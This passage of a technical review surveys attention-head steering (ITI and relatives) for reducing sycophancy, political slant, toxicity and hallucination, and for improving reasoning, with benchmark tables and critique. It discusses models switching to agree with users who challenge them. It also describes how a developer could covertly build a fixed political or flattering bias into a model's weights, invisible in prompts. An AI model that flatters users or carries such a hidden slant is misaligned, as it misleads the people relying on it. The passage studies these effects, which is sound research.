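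Steering the residual stream probably works less well because probes on it give worse directions than probes on the heads do. The stream can't be an inherently worse place to steer, because adding the heads' shifts directly to it would have the same effect.

### Comparison with a system prompt

The system prompt told the model to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements. After the user's challenge, Gemma answered correctly 53.6% of the time with head steering and 48.1% with the prompt. Llama scored 49.3% and 48.2%, a difference of about two questions.

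The prompt also raised the accuracy of the first answer by 10 points in Gemma and 7 in Llama, while steering hardly changed it. A Llama user would therefore get a more accurate first answer with the prompt than with steering, and a second answer of about equal accuracy. Steering has a clearer advantage in reducing the switching rate, which the prompt left unchanged in Gemma and lowered by 14 points in Llama, about half as much as steering did. The main comparison doesn't test the two together, so combining them may be worth trying.

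### What the selected heads attend to

Genadi and colleagues then compared where two groups of Gemma heads attended while the model was writing its apology and second answer. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's doubt and the apology itself. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly.

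One suggested explanation is that steering reduces the model's attention to the user's doubt. It could do so only indirectly, through heads in later layers, because shifting a head's output doesn't change that head's own attention weights.

Attention patterns are also a poor guide to which heads matter. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes the head whose attention changed most when a prompt encouraged sycophancy, but removing it barely changed the model's output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested heads more directly by copying the outputs of single heads from one run of a model into another. It identified a group of heads in the earlier layers that carry the user's opinion and a group in the later layers that retrieve the answer.

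The steered model may still apologise. On the T-Rex question, it told the user they were right to question it, but then repeated the correct answer. Some answers got worse with steering. Greek and Roman statues were brightly painted, but when asked about their colour, the unsteered model gave a muddled second answer about muted earth tones, and the steered model wrote that most were left whitish.

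### Truthfulness and other question sets

In Gemma, steering along ITI's truthful direction made both answers more accurate but had little effect on the switching rate, even though sycophancy and falsehood are related. The two probe directions at the same head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and 32% of the top 32 heads for one behaviour were also in the top 32 for the other.

This overlap is larger than chance would produce, although Genadi and colleagues describe it as limited. Gemma's head outputs have 256 dimensions, and two random directions in that space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero. Two random sets of 32 of its 272 heads would share about 4 heads, compared with the 10 observed. The negative sign is expected, because one direction points towards sycophancy and the other towards truth.

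Steering with vectors from TruthfulQA also reduced switching on other questions, though in most cases by less than on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the switching rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On the science questions in ARC, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. The system prompt didn't help Gemma on either set. In Llama, it did slightly better than steering on MMLU, at 58.3%, and slightly worse on ARC, at 49.6%.

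### Reversing the direction

When Genadi and colleagues pushed Gemma's heads towards sycophancy, the switching rate tended to rise, and when they reversed the sign of α, it tended to fall. The pattern was clearest for values of α between −10 and 10. Shifting the residual stream or the MLPs produced no such consistent pattern.

Raising sycophancy by steering in one direction and lowering it by steering in the other is better evidence of control than a reduction alone. A shift that only disrupted the model would probably have a similar effect both ways, so opposite effects suggest that the direction is related to the behaviour. They also mean that a developer could use the same heads and vectors to make a chatbot either more or less flattering.

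In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) describe a method that works equally well for opposite aims. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters to write statements in the name of each of 552 US lawmakers. They used a standard liberal-to-conservative score for each lawmaker, based on voting records, instead of two groups of examples, and fitted a linear regression to predict this score from each head's output. Predictions from the best head in Llama-2-7B-Chat had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the scores.

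Kim and colleagues then shifted the most predictive heads along the regression weights while the models wrote about issues such as abortion and gun control. A positive α made the text more conservative and a negative one made it more liberal. The correlation between α and the political slant of the text, as rated by GPT-4o, was 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent. Weaker shifts could also produce contradictions. At a strength of 20, Llama wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

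Heads that predicted slant were again not always useful for changing it. Llama had predictive heads in both its first 21 layers and its last 11. Steering heads in the first 21 layers produced a correlation of 0.54 between α and slant, while steering heads in the last 11 had almost no effect.

The main test compares different values of α but doesn't include a prompt that asks for a liberal or conservative statement. Such a prompt would probably work, since the contrast set relies on the models' ability to imitate politicians when asked. Steering is harder for a user to notice, however, because a developer can store a fixed shift in the model's parameters without putting any slanted instructions in the prompt. Kim and colleagues warn that companies could use the method to produce deliberately biased text.

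The side effects may also depend on the language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered 256 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a quarter of the total, and found that the model became more likely to refuse or give useless answers in languages other than English.

### Toxicity

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ITI with prompting and further training. The lead author also led the original ITI paper. The contrast set was 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes in small Olmo-1B models, which they had trained from scratch. Some models were trained only on filtered web text, and others also on text from the internet forum 4chan, for a total of 10% toxic data.

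They gave the models prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences, and scored the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 100. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Training text | Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
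| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

In the clean model, the prompt reduced toxicity more than weak steering on ToxiGen but had no effect on RealToxicityPrompts. RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test because the probes were trained on ToxiGen. Strong steering reduced toxicity much more than the prompt on both sets, but it made the model considerably worse at predicting text. In the model trained on some toxic text, it raised the cross-entropy from 2.62 to 3.23, equivalent to going from about 14 equally likely next tokens to 25. The prompt might have worked better in a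 model trained to follow instructions.

Without steering, the model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the one that hadn't, but with steering it was less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues think that exposure to such text gives a model a more distinct representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to shift without affecting much else. They found more heads with highly accurate toxicity probes in the model trained with 4chan text than in the one trained without it. DPO also worked much better on the model trained with toxic text, so the advantage isn't specific to steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO scored lower for toxicity than medium-strength steering (13.0 compared with 14.3) and damaged the model's predictions less.

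### Medical records and images

A user may also pressure a model into contradicting a document it was given. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built 200 pairs of examples for each behaviour. The examples in each pair share a patient record and question, but one answer follows the record and the other accepts a false claim, such as an allergy that the record doesn't mention. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept only those whose removal reduced the unwanted behaviour, and steered along the mean difference when a detector found a false claim or pressure from the user.

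The models were given 600 series of increasingly insistent false claims. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B eventually gave in on 570 of them. Steering made it hold out longer on 551 and give in sooner on 12. Gemma-3-12B held out longer on 487 with steering and gave in sooner on 48.

A vector computed from such pairs might make a model reject any objection, even a correct one. Tripathi and colleagues checked this by planting a wrong answer in the conversation and asking the model to look at the record again. In 100 attempts, Gemma never denied what the record said and MedGemma denied it twice. This is reassuring, but the request didn't include a specific claim, so the experiment doesn't test how the model responds when a user supplies the right answer.

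The system prompt was deliberately very simple, so the results don't show whether an instruction to trust the record over the user would work as well as steering. Stronger models may not need steering here, since o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to the user in a smaller test with ten records and the same prompt.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, adapted the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their contrast set pairs requests to caption an image with ordinary questions about the same image, rather than true answers with false ones, because the models pay more attention to the image when writing a caption. They trained a classifier on each head to tell the two kinds of request apart, then shifted the heads with the most accurate classifiers by the average difference in activations between the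 two kinds.

On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, this raised average accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3.7 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 5.7 for LLaVA-NeXT. On MMHal-Bench, which requires longer answers, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with hallucinations fell from 63.5% to 51.0%. The best competing method reached 52.2%, a difference of about one answer out of 96.

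Li, Ye and colleagues mainly compared CAI with other steering methods and with changes to decoding. A simpler alternative would be to ask the model to describe the image before it answers. This would be the natural prompting baseline, because the steering vector comes from the effect of such a request.

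## Directions from correct and incorrect reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, including the answer. A model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next, so many of its mistakes can't come from a lack of ability. If its head outputs differ between correct and incorrect attempts, shifting them towards their values in correct attempts might make it succeed more often. A researcher can try this with ITI by changing only the contrast set. In published tests, fixed shifts of this kind have produced a few modest gains and some large losses.

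### Building the contrast set

TruthfulQA came with true and false answers that people had written. For reasoning, the model writes both kinds of example itself. The researcher:

1. takes problems with known answers and samples several traces for each, picking tokens partly at random so that the traces differ;
2. grades the final answers and labels each whole trace correct or incorrect;
3. keeps the problems that have at least one trace of each kind;
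4. records the head outputs on these traces and computes a direction from the two groups.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, built their contrast sets this way, with up to eight samples per problem. They tested steering on three standard benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH-500 and HumanEval. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. MATH-500 has 500 harder problems in subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, graded by running tests on the model's code. A fourth benchmark, MBPP, also tests programming. The traces for the contrast sets came from separate training problems.

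The third step changes which problems the direction comes from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, eight independent samples include both kinds of trace with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 99% for $p = 0.5$, 57% for $p = 0.9$ and 8% for $p = 0.99$. The contrast set therefore contains few problems that the model almost always solves, but ITI applies its shift to those problems too. Llama-3.1-8B solves 86% of GSM8K without steering, so the shift can only do harm on many test problems.

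### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Correct and incorrect traces mostly come from different problems. Most correct traces come from easy problems and most incorrect ones from hard problems, so a direction derived by comparing all correct traces with all incorrect ones reflects difficulty and topic as well as correctness.

Suppose a head's output is the sum of a vector $b_i$ that depends only on problem $i$, a vector $e$ that is present only in correct attempts, and random noise. Let $n_i^+$ and $n_i^-$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect traces for problem $i$, and $N^+$ and $N^-$ the totals. Leaving out the noise, the difference between the pooled means is

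$$\delta_{\text{pooled}} = e + \sum_i \left(\frac{n_i^+}{N^+} - \frac{n_i^-}{N^-}\right) b_i.$$

Suppose a model gets an addition problem right seven times out of eight and an integral right once out of eight. The pooled difference is then $e + 0.75\,(b_{\text{addition}} - b_{\text{integral}})$, which points partly from integrals towards addition.

Subtracting the mean of the incorrect attempts from the mean of the correct ones within each problem removes $b_i$, because both means contain it. One can then average these differences over all problems. Keeping exactly one correct and one incorrect trace per problem also removes $b_i$ from the difference between the pooled means, because each problem then has equal weight in both. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues use within-problem differences for their own steering method and warn that pooled activations would mainly reflect difficulty or topic.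 They describe their ITI baseline only as using correct and incorrect traces as the two contrast sets.

Difficulty can also inflate the scores of probes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a probe's AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both traces come from the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. If each problem has one trace, $\lambda$ is zero, and problem difficulty alone could produce a high AUROC.

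Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the beginning of a trace. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but when comparing traces for the same problem it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. On 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the content of the traces reached 0.873. These results cover only the early part of a trace, so they don't rule out useful information later in the trace.

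Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove every irrelevant difference between correct and incorrect traces. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that gave the correct answer the higher score in 71% of 237 pairs of answers to the same question. In 185 of those pairs, the result appeared later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. The probe was right on 76% of these 185 pairs but only 52% of the rest. A direction computed from such pairs might mainly make a model state its answer later.

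### Which tokens to read

On TruthfulQA, ITI records each head's activation at the last token of a short answer. A reasoning trace can run to hundreds of tokens, so the researcher has several options for which tokens to use.

Activations can be read at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Every attempt at a problem has the same activation there, so correct and incorrect attempts at that problem don't differ. A direction computed from these activations can only distinguish problems the model tends to solve from problems it tends to get wrong. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) reads the heads at this token and uses one attempt per problem.

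Activations at the last token of a trace can reflect the whole solution. But that token comes after the answer, so the difference between correct and incorrect traces may have more to do with the answer's form or the model's confidence in it than with the steps that led to it. ITI would then apply that difference from the first token of a new solution, before it has an answer.

Averaging activations over all tokens, as Li, Guruprasad and colleagues do for their own method, covers the whole solution, but it dilutes an error that affects only a few tokens and gives a trace of 600 tokens twice the weight of one with 300. Reading activations only at the boundaries between steps avoids giving long steps more weight, but it requires traces with recognisable steps.

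### One label for the whole trace

If a solution is sound for nine steps and goes wrong in the tenth, the label "incorrect" still covers all ten. A correct answer can also follow from faulty steps, for instance when two errors cancel out.

A simple model shows what this does to a direction computed from all tokens. Suppose a head outputs $\mu_s$ on average at sound steps and $\mu_f$ at faulty ones. If faulty steps make up a share $a$ of the tokens in correct traces, and sound steps make up a share $b$ of the tokens in incorrect ones, the difference between the two groups is

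$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = (1 - a - b)(\mu_s - \mu_f).$$

If correct traces contain no errors and incorrect ones are sound for 80% of their length, the errors shift the mean activation by only a fifth as much as they would if the incorrect traces were wrong throughout. ITI rescales the vector, so its smaller magnitude doesn't matter. But other differences between the groups, such as the length or layout of the solutions, don't shrink, so they make up a larger part of the direction.

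In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers come with faulty steps. They trained small models on synthetic grade-school math problems for which a program can check each step. All the training traces were valid, and on problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, the model was right 58.0% of the time, and 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors in syntax or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

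The rate may be lower on ordinary problems. Every answer in this test was a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time, so a model could easily reach the right answer by luck.

Automatic grading also introduces labelling errors. Dutta and colleagues point out that a rule that takes the last number in the text as the answer would read 109/33 as 33, and so put a sound solution in the incorrect group. Labelling each step separately would avoid the problem of having one label for a whole trace, but it takes far more work than comparing final answers.

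### Correct and incorrect solutions diverge late

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a solution the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning appears. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the residual stream just before each new step and the final answer.

Between the first two steps, the activation moved almost the same distance in correct and incorrect solutions, 170.1 and 169.8 units. Between the last step and the final answer, it moved 115.0 units in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. Logistic regression predicted whether the answer would be correct from activations at the end of the solution, with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. Activations from early steps gave an AUROC of only about 0.63.

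The AUROC of 0.87 comes from the best layer in a single training run. Over three runs, the best layer averaged 0.852. Length doesn't explain the result, because the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.649, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.847 after Sun and colleagues balanced the solutions for length.

Problem difficulty might explain part of it. There was only one solution per problem, so $\lambda$ in Bulut's formula is zero. The low score for early steps counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because the model has already read the whole question by then. But difficulty may be easier to detect after the model has worked through the problem, for example from the size of its intermediate results.

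The predictor's performance also depended heavily on the kind of text. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without a prescribed format. Probes that identified which step the model had reached transferred much better, so the positions of the steps in activation space seem to generalize better than the signs of a wrong answer.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a similar late change in another model, Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500 and a set of difficult science questions, correct and incorrect traces began with similar levels of uncertainty. Correct traces stayed somewhat less uncertain and became sharply more confident near the end. Incorrect traces were more strongly associated with planning, slow thinking and admitting ignorance. Steering away from these behaviors could make a model sound more certain without making it better at solving the problem, especially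 if it writes about planning mainly when a problem is hard.

These results suggest a mismatch with ITI, which applies the same shift at every token. Sun and colleagues instead added a vector just before the final answer, pointing away from the activations typical of a finished solution, to make the model work for longer. Using it on every GSM8K problem raised accuracy by 0.38 percentage points (about 5 of 1,319 problems). Using it only when their predictor predicted a wrong answer raised accuracy by 0.76 points (about 10 problems). The GSM8K vector also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2% (9 of 500 problems).

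### ITI on full solutions

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues used ITI as a baseline for their own method, which corrects a head only when its output moves towards outputs typical of errors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the change in accuracy as a number of problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Without ITI (% correct) | With ITI (% correct) | Change in problems solved |
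|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MATH-500 | 47.8 [42.8–51.6] | 49.8 [45.6–54.0] | +10 of 500 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 86.0 [84.1–87.9] | 85.5 [83.6–87.4] | −7 of 1,319 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 56.1 [49.4–64.0] | 57.3 [49.4–64.6] | +2 of 164 |
| Llama | MBPP | 56.2 [51.5–60.9] | 54.8 [50.1–59.5] | −6 of 427 |
| Gemma | MATH-500 | 61.4 [57.2–65.6] | 64.6 [60.4–68.8] | +16 of 500 |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 89.9 [88.7–91.1] | 91.3 [89.7–92.7] | +18 of 1,319 |
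| Gemma | HumanEval | 56.0 [48.2–63.4] | 46.3 [38.4–53.7] | −16 of 164 |
| Gemma | MBPP | 58.7 [54.3–63.5] | 55.7 [51.1–60.4] | −13 of 427 |

Both versions of the model answered the same problems, so the overlapping intervals in every row don't settle whether the changes are real. That depends on how many results changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If ITI had no real effect and $c$ results changed in total, the net change would have a standard error of $\sqrt{c}$. Llama's gain of 10 on MATH-500 exceeds two standard errors only if fewer than 25 results changed. Gemma's loss of 16 on HumanEval exceeds two standard errors if fewer than 64 of the 164 results changed, which is much easier to satisfy. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues don't report these counts, but the loss on HumanEval looks better supported than Llama's gain on MATH-500.

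The paper suggests that steering at every token disrupts code syntax even when the model's reasoning is sound. This explanation fits Gemma's results but not Llama's, which barely changed on HumanEval.

The gain for Llama on MATH-500 is weaker still once the search for settings is taken into account. These are the scores for all nine combinations of the number of heads $K$ and strength $\alpha$:

| Heads steered | α = 0.5 (% correct) | α = 1 (% correct) | α = 5 (% correct) |
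|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 29.8 |
| 48 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 21.4 |
| 96 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 31.4 |

The 49.8% in the main comparison is the best result from the nine settings, and the search used MATH-500 itself. The six settings with weaker shifts average 48.1%, practically the same as the 47.8% without steering. At $\alpha = 5$, accuracy fell sharply, and with 48 heads it dropped to less than half the level without steering.

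The original ITI experiments on truthfulness used a strength of 15, three times as high. The units may differ, since not all implementations multiply the shift by the standard deviation of each head's output. Reasoning is probably also easier to disrupt, because a short answer about a superstition can be oddly worded and still be true, while a single wrong digit can make a calculation wrong, and a long solution gives the model many more chances to write one.

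ITI did better at generating molecules. With GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the share of chemically valid outputs from 50.4% to 57.8%, a gain of 37 molecules out of 500. The molecules bound slightly less strongly to the target protein on average, and Li, Guruprasad and colleagues suspect that steering pushed the model towards common, generic structures.

*ChainSearch* (2026) also reports no consistent improvement from shifting heads along correctness directions, using a search task built to test this kind of steering.

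### ITI with short-answer prompts

Dutta and colleagues also ran ITI as a baseline and found much larger effects. Their own method uses the same kind of vector but chooses heads by the predicted effect of each head on the model's next token. Their prompts ask for a direct answer. SVAMP is a set of one-step arithmetic word problems. The numbers in brackets are average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Without ITI (% correct) | With ITI (% correct) |
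|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 (93) | 73.8 (132) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 (48) | 68.7 (45) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 (345) | 23.6 (409) |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 (68) | 71.9 (45) |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 (22) | 44.3 (78) |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 (250) | 30.6 (56) |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 (67) | 22.3 (52) |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 (3) | 64.0 (46) |
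| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 (347) | 30.3 (872) |

ITI lowered accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons, often by 20 points or more. Dutta and colleagues report slightly lower scores elsewhere for some of the unsteered models, such as 40.8% instead of 42.4% for Llama on MATH-500, but the differences are too small to matter here.

The losses were most likely this large because the shifts were strong. Dutta and colleagues steered only 8 heads, but they tried strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result. A search that included very weak shifts would have found settings that score close to the unsteered model, as the search by Li, Guruprasad and colleagues did. The results therefore show that strong shifts to these heads lower the score, but not whether weak shifts would help.

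The direction may also be poor. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it came from 800 problems that the model had answered correctly and 800 others that it had answered incorrectly, so it probably partly reflects how easy a problem is. Pushing a model in that direction could make it reason less. This fits Qwen's results on MATH-500, where ITI shortened its answers from 250 tokens to 56. But Gemma's answers on the same benchmark became more than twice as long, so the damage can't have the same cause everywhere.

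The prompts help explain the one improvement, on GSM8K with Llama. Qwen's prompt explicitly forbids showing any working, while Llama's is only "Give me the answer directly", so Llama sometimes writes out steps anyway. With ITI, its answers were about 40% longer and accuracy rose by 7 points. Without steering, Llama scores 83.4% when prompted to work step by step, almost 10 points more than with ITI. The full solutions in the other experiment scored 86.0% before steering, and ITI did not improve them. Most of the improvement probably came from getting the model to write more steps, which a user can do more easily with a prompt.

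Other work on steering supports this explanation. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), a mean-difference vector made Gemma-2-9B begin its GSM8K answers with "First". Accuracy was 58.7%, close to what the model achieved when the researchers put that word at the start of its answers instead. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the vector produced the opening "If" and 13.0% accuracy, compared with 16.4% when the word was inserted by hand. Both results could occur even if the vector contained nothing about correct reasoning beyond a useful way to begin.

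### Multiple-choice tests and residual-stream vectors

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* tests ITI on seven multiple-choice benchmarks with three models of about 7 billion parameters. The contrast is between correct and incorrect answer options, so the model doesn't write a trace. Compared with ordinary few-shot prompting, ITI lowered accuracy in 18 of 21 cases, left it unchanged in two and raised it by 0.02 points in one. The largest losses were in mathematics:

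| Model | Math-MC without ITI (% correct) | Math-MC with ITI (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.8 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 40.0 | 24.5 |

The researchers chose ITI's strength by how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy rather than by accuracy alone, which puts ITI at a disadvantage in this comparison. In all three models, the score with ITI is 61.4% of the score without it. The ratio is also the same for every model on HellaSwag (91.6%) and MMLU (96.2%). Separate experiments on three different models would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so these results deserve little weight until someone repeats them.

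Weak probes may also contribute to ITI's poor performance here. CORAL's calibration probes on single heads explained at most 8.5% of the variation, and 2.2% on average. Ranking such weak probes provides little basis for choosing ITI's 48 heads.

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, steered the residual stream instead of single heads. They read the activations at the final token of each example and added a vector at the middle layer. They struggled to choose examples of bad reasoning. Asking the model for a wrong answer worked poorly, perhaps because giving a wrong answer on request is itself good reasoning. They instead used either problems the model had answered incorrectly or strings of 75 random characters. A vector computed with random characters may represent little more than the difference between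 a sensible problem and nonsense.

The method improved Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, but only with a negative strength, which would normally mean steering away from correct reasoning. The sign may be meaningless, because Højer and colleagues computed the vector with principal component analysis, which finds a line through the data but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive. Accuracy also rose and fell irregularly as they varied the strength. A vector from simple deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which improved GSM8K accuracy almost as much as one from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors capture something common to different reasoning tasks. The improvement could equally come from a general change in how the model writes its answers, since they didn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same length.

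## Choosing heads by their effect on the output

A probe can be accurate on a head whose output hardly changes what the model writes. Dutta and colleagues' method, COMPASS, therefore keeps ITI's mean-difference vectors but chooses heads by how shifting each one should change the first token of the answer. It raised accuracy on every model and benchmark in their main tests, including several where ITI had greatly reduced it. Most of the improvement probably comes from getting the model to write out its working.

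### The score

COMPASS has five steps:

1. The model answers each training problem once, using a prompt that asks for the answer directly. The researcher records every head's output at the last prompt token.
2. The researcher grades the answers and labels each problem correct or incorrect.
3. For each head, the researcher computes the mean-difference direction $u_l^h$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ along it, as in ITI.
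4. The researcher counts how often each token comes first in correct answers and in incorrect ones. The two sets of frequencies are $p_+$ and $p_-$, and their difference is $\Delta p = p_+ - p_-$.
5. Each head gets a score for how strongly its shift favours tokens that tend to begin correct answers. The eight heads with the highest scores in the last layers then receive ITI's shift.

If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token, the formula for a head is

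$$s_l^h = \big\langle W_U^\top \Delta p,\; \sigma_l^h\, Q_l^h u_l^h \big\rangle = \sum_t \Delta p(t)\, \big(W_U\, \sigma_l^h\, Q_l^h u_l^h\big)_t .$$

The product $\sigma_l^h u_l^h$ is the shift applied to the head when $\alpha = 1$. The output projection $Q_l^h$ maps this shift into the residual stream, and $W_U$ converts it into a change in the logit of every token $t$. The sum weights each change by $\Delta p(t)$, so a token that begins 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has a weight of 0.4. The head's score is therefore the average logit change for the first tokens of correct answers minus that for the first tokens of incorrect ones. A shift that raises all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and scores zero.

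In the example that Dutta and colleagues plot, correct answers often began with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, which opens a mathematical expression. Suppose these were the only two tokens, and "To" began 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Then $\Delta p = (0.4, -0.4)$. Suppose also that the residual stream has two dimensions, the first setting the score of "To" and the second the score of the dollar sign.

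Now take two heads, A and B, that have identical outputs on every problem, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Any probe would be equally accurate on both. They differ only in their output projections:

$$Q_A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_B = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, head A's shift adds $(1, 0)$ to the stream and head B's adds $(0, 1)$, so their scores are 0.4 and −0.4. If the two tokens start out equally likely, steering head A at $\alpha = 2$ raises the probability of "To" to 88%, while steering head B lowers it to 12%. Probe accuracy gives no reason to prefer either head, and steering both would leave the two tokens equally likely.

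### Why only the last layers

Every later layer can amplify, redirect or cancel a head's contribution before it reaches the output. The formula leaves out these changes, so scores from different depths aren't comparable. Dutta and colleagues add up the positive scores in each layer and find that the total stays near zero for about the first two thirds of the network, then rises sharply in the last few layers. They consider only groups of layers that start somewhere in this rise and run to the end of the model.

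They choose among these groups and set $\alpha$ by accuracy on 300 problems separate from the training and test problems. To compare the groups fairly, they match the total length of the vectors added to the stream. In the comparisons they plot, the last layer alone worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last two layers worked best for Qwen3-4B.

Steering only the last layer greatly limits the method, because no attention layer follows it and the shift therefore can't change what the model reads from earlier tokens. The eight shifts add up to one fixed vector, which passes through a single MLP and a normalisation step and then changes the scores for the next token. The shifts can affect Llama's later reasoning only through the words it generates. The paper's title, *Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models*, therefore claims more than this result supports, since the calculations may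 take place in layers the method doesn't steer.

### Results

The numbers in brackets are average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct prompt (% correct) | With COMPASS (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 (93) | 83.7 (143) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 (48) | 85.7 (81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 (345) | 45.2 (515) |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 (68) | 89.8 (138) |
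| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 (22) | 90.7 (68) |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 (250) | 77.8 (404) |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 (67) | 88.0 (140) |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 (3) | 79.3 (51) |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 (347) | 79.8 (366) |

The gains on GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance. They average 23 points, although the paper's abstract gives 16, which is close to the average for Llama and Qwen alone. Llama's gain on MATH-500 is much smaller: it solves 14 more of the 500 problems.

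Dutta and colleagues also tested Fractional Reasoning, which steers every layer along the difference between activations under a chain-of-thought prompt and a direct prompt. It came fairly close to COMPASS on several benchmarks, scoring 79.9% with Llama and 88.3% with Qwen on GSM8K. It matched COMPASS on MATH-500 with Qwen and beat it on SVAMP with Gemma, scoring 85.6%, though its answers were usually longer.

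The vectors and heads also raised accuracy on problems from other sources. On GSM-Plus, which consists of altered versions of GSM8K's test problems, the settings from GSM8K raised accuracy from 60.4% to 71.1% for Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% for Qwen. On HARP, a set of problems from US mathematics competitions, the settings from the MATH training data raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.4% to 49.1%. They raised Llama's only from 21.5% to 22.7%, and Llama's answers became twice as long.

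### Controls

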